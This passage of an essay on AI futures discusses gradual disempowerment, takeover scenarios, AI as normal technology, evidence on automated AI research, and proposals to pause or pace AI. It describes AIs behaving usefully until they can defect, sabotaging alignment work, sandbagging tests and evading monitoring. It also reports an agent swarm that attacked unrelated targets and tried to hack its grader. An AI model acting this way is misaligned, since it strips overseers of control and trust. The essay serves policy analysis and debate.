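Workers can buy as much as before, and they may live better if AI also brings new medicines and entertainment. But their share of the economy is a tenth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet their basic needs.

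Workers' smaller share of income matters because influence often depends on it. With a flat income tax of 30%, workers pay 18 in both cases, but that is 60% of the government's revenue before the change and 6% after it. A general strike that once would have bankrupted the state would now cost it little. If both groups spend 1% of their income on politics, workers outspend everyone else 0.6 to 0.4 before the change and are outspent 9.4 to 0.6 after it.

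Redistribution could make workers comfortable at far less cost than restoring their former share of total income. Doubling their income would take a transfer of 60, or 6.4% of all other income. Returning their share to 60% would take a transfer of 540, or 57% of all other income, and nine-tenths of workers' income would then come from the government. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud said that people living on a universal basic income could improve their position only by persuading the government to give their group more, and that many would feel forced to become full-time activists.

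A relative loss can also turn into an absolute one. If the price of land rises in line with output, the same wages buy a tenth as much land, and housing and food could become more expensive too.

### Two earlier accounts

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) had already described a slow catastrophe with a different cause. Machine learning is best at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to train a system to persuade Bob to vote for Alice than to help him work out whether she would create the kind of society he wants. As such systems take over, the measures stop reflecting what they were supposed to track. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors in ever more profitable companies try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

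In this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people notice such problems and fix them for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for anyone to fix without more machine learning, which optimizes for another measurable goal. People do get richer for some time, so experts can reasonably disagree about whether anything is wrong.

He also describes a faster ending, in which years of gradual change make a sudden takeover possible. An AI that wants influence will do well in training, because doing well is how it gets influence. Such AIs behave usefully until society depends on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if they failed together. A war or natural disaster then sets off a chain of failures, and the AIs stop cooperating.

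Both of Christiano's stories assume that developers fail to make AIs try to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that people could lose control even if developers succeeded.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) separates decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large event that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, which weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have destroyed trust, and AI surveillance is everywhere. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

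Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread across the world, but the world recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Her scenario also differs from the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where institutions needn't break down and may work better than ever while doing less and less for people.

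*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises both papers for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and an invention still has to be adopted. Jedlička therefore expects the future to branch or reverse, and thinks that the mere expectation of superhuman AI could cause major social conflict before the AI arrives.

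This is a serious gap in any scenario where society moves towards disaster without opposition. However, movements have usually won by withholding labour, votes or taxes, and people would lose that leverage under gradual disempowerment. Resistance is therefore much more likely to work early. It also has to work in more than one country, since Christiano expects states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily.

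### Would aligned AI warn people?

Some people, including Greenblatt, who estimated the deaths from a takeover, object that if every person had an AI that faithfully served them, it could warn them that they were losing power and help them keep it. Shareholders and presidents don't want to be powerless, so they would ask their AIs what was coming and vote or act accordingly.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* develops the point for each of the three systems. People will no longer earn wages, but if AIs own nothing, all income will go to the humans who own capital, and AIs can invest it for them. These owners will also decide which books and films make money. As for the state, a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and they could ask truthful AIs how to avoid collectively losing control. On this view, most people may well lose their power, but to other people.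 In the notes' estimate, scenarios in which aligned AI still leaves every human powerless are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author commented on Mowshowitz's article that even perfectly loyal AIs may fail to solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. If several states in an arms race each had a superhuman diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to make threats they couldn't take back. The co-author was unsure which would happen, and said it depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter.

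The same comment compares people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some monkeys have honest human representatives, but other humans, who spend all their effort on getting rich, gradually outbid the monkeys for the land. Even monkeys with investments eventually have to sell, and then go broke paying rent.

Whether the representatives fall behind depends on how much is lost by keeping people in charge, and on whether the loss happens once or continually. Suppose one of two equally large companies hands everything to AI and doubles in size each year. If the other gives up 10% of its size at the start to keep humans in control, and then grows equally fast, it will always be nine-tenths as large as its rival. If human control instead slows its growth, so that it becomes only 1.8 times as large each year, it will be 35% as large after ten years and 0.5% after fifty.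 Critics of the paper tend to expect a one-time loss. Mowshowitz expects a continuing one, because people who insist on understanding and approving decisions will always be slower than people who don't.

Governments could remove this disadvantage by imposing the same rules on everyone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and giving people AI delegates, but they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. Owners keep their wealth only as long as others respect their property rights. Duvenaud says in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover* that he thinks those rights could erode.

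Some of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means, because an AI that merely obeys its owner may not insist on a warning the owner doesn't want to hear. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the threat most convincing when AIs are only partly aligned, meaning that they have no desire for power but aren't fully truthful or devoted to people's interests. In the version it finds most persuasive, about 20 leading companies sell such AIs, and customers who want comforting answers gradually outnumber those who want true ones.

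The same notes give a reason to doubt that this halfway state would last. Millions of superintelligent AIs would be working on alignment for years while people slowly lost power. If the AIs were aligned well enough to make progress, each generation would make the next better aligned. If they weren't, they would make little progress and might sabotage the work. This is a new argument for the two-outcome claim, because it suggests that even AIs that start in the middle end up either well aligned or badly misaligned. The notes include an exception, in which AIs neither help much nor do any harm, and people notice this but still don't fix it.

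### A middle outcome or a slower route to the bad one?

A gradual loss of control is not itself a moderate outcome, because the speed of a change is a poor guide to where it ends. People could lose power over fifty years and then starve, while an AI that took over in a day could leave everyone healthy and rich. A gradual path does weaken the idea that a single moment decides everything.

Kulveit and colleagues call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe in its own right, and argue that it could plausibly lead to extinction because keeping people well takes a substantial share of the world's resources. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the resources one human uses might support millions of virtual beings who seem more sympathetic and morally superior, so keeping a "legacy human" alive could come to look irresponsible.

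Extinction might also become unavoidable long before people die. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by the AI researcher known as Davidad that an irreversible loss of control could be one to five years away, while extinction would take ten to twenty. In the years between, people could be alive and even prosperous, much as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, but that would not count as a middle outcome.

Gradual disempowerment may stop short of extinction, which would make it a real middle outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment with survivors as a separate outcome, in which people may remain numerous and prosperous. It measures their influence on a scale from 0 to 1 and calls the loss permanent only if they also have no realistic way to regain it. Keeping people alive would cost a rich AI economy very little, as the estimates for a takeover showed, and AIs that had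 served people faithfully seem more likely to do so than AIs that had never cared about them. One commenter on Mowshowitz's article imagines humans as housecats, well looked after among powerful creatures whose activities they can't understand. If a small group of people ends up with the power instead, the result resembles the committee's rule in *AI 2027*.

The long-run future could also have intermediate value. In Christiano's slow scenario, human values are still one of many influences, though not a strong one, when civilisation spreads to the stars. If they guide the use of a tenth of all resources, and value is proportional to resources, the future has at least a tenth of its potential value, which is poor but clearly better than nothing.

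Whether people and AIs could share power for long depends on whether losing influence, on balance, makes further losses easier or harder. If each loss makes the next one easier, as Kulveit and colleagues believe, a society where people hold half the power will slide towards one where they have none, unless they act early enough to reverse it. A slow process can then lead to two outcomes, as a fast one does, but with a tipping point instead of a single decisive moment. If resistance grows as people lose influence, as Jedlička expects, the slide can stop partway, and people and AIs could share power for a long time.

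## AI as normal technology: the case for gradual change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, and they think people can stay in control throughout. They make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything.

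"AI as Normal Technology" is mainly relevant to premise 1, that AI passes quickly from human level to overwhelming superiority. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen, but their main argument doesn't depend on that doubt. They think AI does good or harm when people use it, not when researchers develop it, so they expect that even a sudden jump in ability would change the world slowly.

### From invention to everyday use

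A technology goes through invention, innovation and diffusion before it changes society. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, and diffusion brings those products into ordinary use. Diffusion begins with individuals learning to use a product and ends with organisations, laws and customs adapting to it. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides on the essay.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
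|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Limited computing power, and researchers who crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Unreliable results, and know-how that organisations never write down |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to change their habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | The need to reorganise firms and change laws |

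Electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

Safety concerns slow diffusion further. AlphaZero, an AI that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours to surpass every human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but the process took over two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Caution is often justified. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which happens only once the doctor suspects it.

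*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, objects that hospitals and courts are the most cautious users, while the most aggressive users determine the pace of adoption. It cites a finding that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. It also argues that self-driving cars may have needed two decades only because AI learned inefficiently. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and future AI could learn more from less experience.

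Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in their newsletter in September 2025. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included having it transcribe their notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These numbers are old for a fast-moving field, but they show that access can spread much faster than serious use. The point about driving is harder to answer, because better learning would remove one of the limits on diffusion, though regulators would still have to give permission.

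### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and not intelligence. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools. They see AI as another such tool, so the relevant comparison is between AI and people who are using AI. They expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where a person working with a machine can do little better than defer to it. For example, they predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

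The AI Futures Project replies by citing a joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses similar reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define in odd cases, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. Nobody can say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

The distinction is still useful because a loss of control takes two steps. AI has to become capable enough to gain power, and then use that power against people. Those who fear superintelligence generally assume that a sufficiently capable AI will gain power, so they try to give it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power. Companies could give each AI access only to what its task requires, monitor it while it works, and install circuit breakers that halt it when something goes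 wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do this partly out of self-interest, because a poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes.

Competition could undermine this, as it does in the account of gradual disempowerment. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if a company makes humans approve every decision, either the humans will start approving without really checking or the company will lose to a less careful rival, so they prefer looser forms of oversight. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it needs separate study. This is a large omission, because armies are among the organisations most likely to give AI real power in order to keep up with an enemy. The AI Futures Project names the military, government and AI companies as the users who matter most.

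### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They doubt that anyone can meaningfully estimate its probability, so they recommend policies that help whether or not the danger is real. Their general aim is resilience, which means limiting the damage from shocks and recovering from them.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords, to illustrate the case for defences outside the model. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a thief. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training therefore protect people better than a model trained to refuse. The same defences would work against a misaligned AI that sent phishing emails.

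Some policies would help in one future and do harm in another. Letting anyone download powerful models prevents a few companies from controlling AI and gives defenders better tools. But if one of those models were an uncontrollable superintelligence, nobody could withdraw it. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously accept such policies for now, while preparing to change course. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they warn that governments that neglect resilience will resort to harsher and less effective measures.

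Resilience is a suitable defense against AI that people can still beat, but it would be much less useful against an AI that waits to act until it is sure to win, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*.

### The 2026 restatement

In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In its founding statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. A year earlier, the guide had said that the field was nowhere close to this.

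Kapoor and colleagues chart responses to AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI's improvement. Defenders of existing institutions take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously, which they think few people do.

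Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where an enthusiast says superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years. They agree with the sceptic but think the next question is how to make trials faster, perhaps by testing more drugs in computer simulations.

The restatement concedes much about the speed of technical progress and bases the case for gradual change on organisations and institutions, which makes the case harder to refute with a new model or benchmark. The same obstacles that delay cures also give people time to notice mistakes, so removing these obstacles speeds up both the benefits and the dangers. The plan therefore depends on choosing the right obstacles to remove.

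### Two worlds in the middle

*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, had already named the futures that this view makes possible. It described five possibilities without giving them probabilities. In "AI-Fizzle", progress stalls and AI disappoints, much as nuclear power did. "Singularia" is a utopia run by benevolent machines, and in "Paperclipalypse" machines wipe people out.

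The other two worlds lie between these extremes. In both, AI changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and civilisation continues in a recognisable form. In "Futurama", AI does much expert work cheaply, people still use it as a tool, and poverty falls. In "AI-Dystopia", the same technology brings mass surveillance, job losses and a tiny rich elite, and rulers no longer depend on people who might refuse orders.

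Futurama and AI-Dystopia differ mainly in their politics, since they rest on much the same technical assumptions. Aaronson and Barak add that some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia, just as people now disagree about whether modern capitalism is a success. Outcomes of this kind can vary by degrees, contrary to the two-outcome claim.

However, the claim is only about what happens once someone builds superintelligence, and nobody in Futurama or AI-Dystopia has done so. Someone who believes the claim could accept that both worlds are possible and say that they come before the choice between extinction and utopia. Only a civilisation that continued recognisably after superintelligence arrived would refute the claim. One commenter on the post came close to suggesting this by asking for a sixth world, in which civilisation changes quickly and dramatically,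 with both good and bad results.

### How far AI has automated AI research

Premise 1 depends heavily on whether AI can take over AI research. Evidence from 2026 shows that AI is rapidly automating the parts that are easy to check, but much less of the rest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures from November. Without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development.

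*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by a team that included Kapoor and Narayanan, tested agents on whole research projects. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other about detecting when data have changed. Because neither paper was public, the agents couldn't look up the answers. They had six days, internet access and thousands of dollars to spend on AI models and computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

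The agents did all the engineering themselves but made little progress on the questions. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, according to Infobae's *Un estudio demostró que la IA no está lista* (2026). *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's own account, says the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. When other AIs reviewed the work and correctly found problems, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning their experiments.

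Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. But Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* from the research group Epoch AI, found something similar with a different method. They asked agents to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. Agents may improve quickly on either test, so the results are better evidence about 2026 than about later years.

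Google DeepMind has produced evidence for both gradual and rapid change. In October it reported no significant speed-up of its AI research as a whole, based on a survey of 12 senior staff. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian news article about the report, AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human correction. An internal index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase in pace was not statistically significant.

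According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), the following month DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement with making its models better and its releases faster. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* adds that he denied any big, sudden change and attributed much of the improvement to investments made six or seven months earlier. His statements are compatible with the October report if AI's help is real but still modest.

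The share of code changes that DeepMind's staff handed over entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. It will reach 100% in about two years if it keeps growing by the same proportion every five months, but will take more than eight years if it keeps rising by 4.4 percentage points every five months. Specialists at the leading companies mostly seem to expect faster progress than either projection. Those interviewed for a report by the firm Gladstone AI thought that full recursive self-improvement would begin within 3 to 12 months.

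### More code than software

Software is a good test of whether AI's ability turns quickly into results, because AI is especially good at programming and few regulations stand in the way. Two large studies found that it doesn't. In one, researchers from MIT and the Wharton School examined the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that when developers used agents that work alongside them, lines of code rose by 741% and pull requests (proposed changes to a program) by 65%, but software releases rose by only 20%.

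Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026. After companies introduced AI agents, they produced 30% more code but completed tasks and major features no faster, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The time between proposing a change and merging it into the program rose by 49%, and reviewers asked for corrections almost twice as often.

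*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, another essay from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, compares software engineering to a sandwich. People decide what to make, make it and deliver it, and AI mostly speeds up the middle layer. Financial Times figures cited in CursDeGuvernare's *Boom în industria globală de coding și servicii IT* provide some evidence against their view. Launches of new iPhone apps were 55% above their level in January 2024, and registrations of new websites had risen 34% in a year. Much of this may come from individuals making simple apps. AI can evidently spread quickly where one person makes all the decisions and no large company has to reorganise.

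But these obstacles may disappear suddenly. If humans do a fraction *s* of the work at their old speed and AI does the rest instantly, total output rises by a factor of 1/*s*.

| Share of work humans still do | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 83% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 1% | 100 times |

The first row matches the 20% rise in releases. Automating the first half of the work doubles output, while going from 90% to 99% automated multiplies it by ten. AI research might therefore speed up only slightly until shortly before it speeds up enormously. This weakens the 2026 evidence against premise 1, since both sides should expect a small speed-up now. The calculation leaves out limits that don't involve people, such as scarce computing power and slow experiments, which could hold back even fully automated research.

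### If superintelligence comes before diffusion

The AI Futures Project's main reply is that AI can become superintelligent without spreading through the economy first. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that AI companies are lightly regulated, skilled at using AI and already quick to adopt their own models. Hospitals and factories could adopt AI decades later without slowing these companies down. A company with a superintelligence could then use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

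Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, published his own forecasts in June 2026 in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and thinks there is about a 50% chance it will exist by 2034. He then estimates how long several later milestones would take, assuming no nuclear war or similar disaster and no international pause.

| Milestone after AGI | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
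|---|---|---|---|
| AI is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | No useful estimate |
| AI with its own labs and factories could make a century of technological progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

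His median estimates have clearly superhuman AI arriving six years before ordinary AI has spread through half of knowledge work. He allows ten years for that spread, half the time personal computers took, because AI has spread faster so far and could itself help companies adopt the technology. He thinks it might take longer, mainly because of regulation.

The third row is less favourable to the reply. An AI that could compress a century into a year is closer to the overwhelming superiority of premise 1, and Alexander's median for it is ten years, the same as for diffusion. He also suggests that diffusion may limit such an AI, because new technology usually comes from many people tinkering with existing technology. If each advance takes more than a year to spread, no intelligence could produce a century of advances in a year. By his numbers, genius-level AI will probably arrive in a half-adapted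 society, but the chance that the most extreme kind will do so is roughly even.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A brilliant AI in a data center would still need permission to run a drug trial or operate a power grid. The argument is convincing as long as people can refuse permission. Alexander thinks superhuman persuasion would be the easiest way around their refusal. The prediction about persuasion therefore matters a great deal, because external limits would be weak against an AI that could talk the officials enforcing them into almost anything.

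Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. If they are wrong, they expect to be "wrong wholesale" rather than slightly wrong. A reader unsure which side is right might therefore give most weight to two very different futures, one of which is slow change under human control.

### Does slow diffusion prevent extreme outcomes or postpone them?

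The original essay covers only a limited period. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and say that progress won't stop there but that they don't know what comes next. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the industrial revolution, who could usefully have thought about factories but not about computers. This limit is reasonable for a guide to policy, but it means the essay can't rule out extreme outcomes after that period.

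A long period of normal technology could end in several ways. Aaronson and Barak note that humanity could move from one of their worlds to another, and that the AIs in Paperclipalypse might pretend to be docile tools, like those in Futurama, until they were ready to act. Diffusion may also create the danger it seems to delay, as in gradual disempowerment. Alexander likewise thinks people could pass the point of no return because AI controls too much of the economy and government.

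Whether a middle outcome between extinction and utopia can last depends on how the risk changes over time. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 2% chance of leaving the middle for one of the extremes. The chance of still being there is then 36% after fifty years and 13% after a hundred, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the annual risk instead starts at 2% and halves every decade, the chance of staying in the middle forever is about 67%. Delay alone doesn't reduce the annual risk. People would have to use the time to build safeguards that keep improving, even as AI becomes more capable and cheaper to build.

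If superintelligence were delayed by fifty years, most adults alive today would live out their lives without seeing either extinction or utopia. The delay alone would not help the people alive when superintelligence arrived, or make the long-run future any better. But people would by then have decades of experience controlling weaker systems, and could still decide not to build superintelligence.

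## Proposals to stop short of superintelligence

The two-outcome claim applies only if somebody builds superintelligence, so it allows for a middle outcome if nobody does. Soares assigns about half of the probability to intermediate outcomes in a future without superintelligence. But most proposals to hold back would only delay superintelligence. A delay may make the good outcome more likely, but only a lasting halt would add a middle outcome.

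### Powerful tools without AGI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks people can have the benefits of AI without building anything that could replace them. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes AGI as combining high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (working across many fields) and high intelligence (doing cognitive tasks well). An AI that lacks one of these can still be a tool. A chess program that beats every human is intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot that needs a person's approval at each step is general but not autonomous. Aguirre wants to keep developers from combining all three at or above the level of the best humans.

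Governments would enforce this mainly by regulating computing power. Developers would have to report how much they use, and hard caps would limit how much they could use to train a model, which affects how capable it becomes, and to run it, which affects how fast it can work. Chip makers could build the caps into their hardware, much as phone makers build in security features. Developers who combined the three properties anyway would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Those who built more limited systems would have some protection from this liability.

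Autonomy is the hardest of the three properties to control. Anyone can turn a general chatbot into an agent by writing a program that feeds its answers back to it as new instructions and lets it operate other software. The rules would therefore have to cover people who assemble agents as well as companies that train models.

### An international ban

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a treaty to stop work towards superintelligence everywhere. All large collections of advanced AI chips would have to be kept where international inspectors can monitor them. Nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence needs, so they would set the threshold for monitoring very low, for example at eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also ban the publication of research that makes AI more efficient. If a country built an illegal data center and diplomacy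 failed, other countries would have to be willing to destroy it, with an air strike if necessary.

These measures are severe because Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, wherever it is made. A ban in only one country would therefore not protect even that country's citizens. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5% will find the same measures much harder to justify, since enforcing them could start a war.

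### Slowing down without stopping

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says AI has been improving drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors. The essay also gives a more alarming account of the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

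Amodei proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic has committed to do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Training would continue throughout. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models can show researchers what goes wrong, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

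In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law that would include speed limits on self-improvement. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, each leading company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

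A waiting period would matter most if AI began to improve very quickly. If each model could build its successor in two weeks, a company could go through 26 generations in a year without a wait, but only three or four with a 90-day wait. The same rule would hardly affect a company that took a year to build each model. Amodei's proposal would therefore limit the speed of AI's rise (premise 1) without ruling out eventual superintelligence.

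### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On November 30, a few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that it could monitor its models.

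The argument contradicts the all-or-nothing view that the right aims are enough to secure a good future. It also allows for an unusual middle outcome, in which AI exceeds people by a limited amount and people stay in charge. But the limits may not hold AI there for long, since Altman and Brockman intend them to rise. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), a Spanish-language opinion piece, points out that the two also name no number, deadline or referee, and give governments no role. OpenAI's earlier plan, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), was firmer about enforcement. It suggested a cap on how fast AI's capabilities could grow each year and an international authority to inspect the most powerful projects.

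### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose the passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This is the same perplexity the model would have if it had treated four tokens as equally likely at each step. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call log-perplexity or loss. It is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69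 for the second.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity of several OpenAI models on the company's own code. The middle columns below convert these scores, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
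| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2 | About 50% | Transformative abilities that nobody can yet name |

Small differences multiply over a passage, so a model at 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage about 3 million times the probability that a model at 0.91 does. Pachocki wants companies to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. In his essay, he doesn't say where the limit should be. He also gives no human score on the same text, so readers can't use the scale to tell how far a model exceeds people.

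Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss depends only on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to write code, solve problems and behave as an assistant, which can make it much more capable with almost no change in loss.

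Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.88, yet scores only 137. A minimum loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily evade the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. Even an honest company would have a reason to do less pretraining and more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make an AI's behavior differ from what people intend. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. A limit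 that encouraged more of this training might therefore make AI less safe.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies, and he proposed using it alongside other measurements. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but have about the same perplexity, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between. Pretraining has improved quickly again since then. Perplexity does have an advantage over a cap on computing power, because it also reflects better pretraining algorithms.

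Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The last is closest to what premise 1 describes. But a model that recognised a test might deliberately do badly on it, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, so these measures are open to manipulation too.

### What could break a halt

The proposals ask for very different amounts of restraint.

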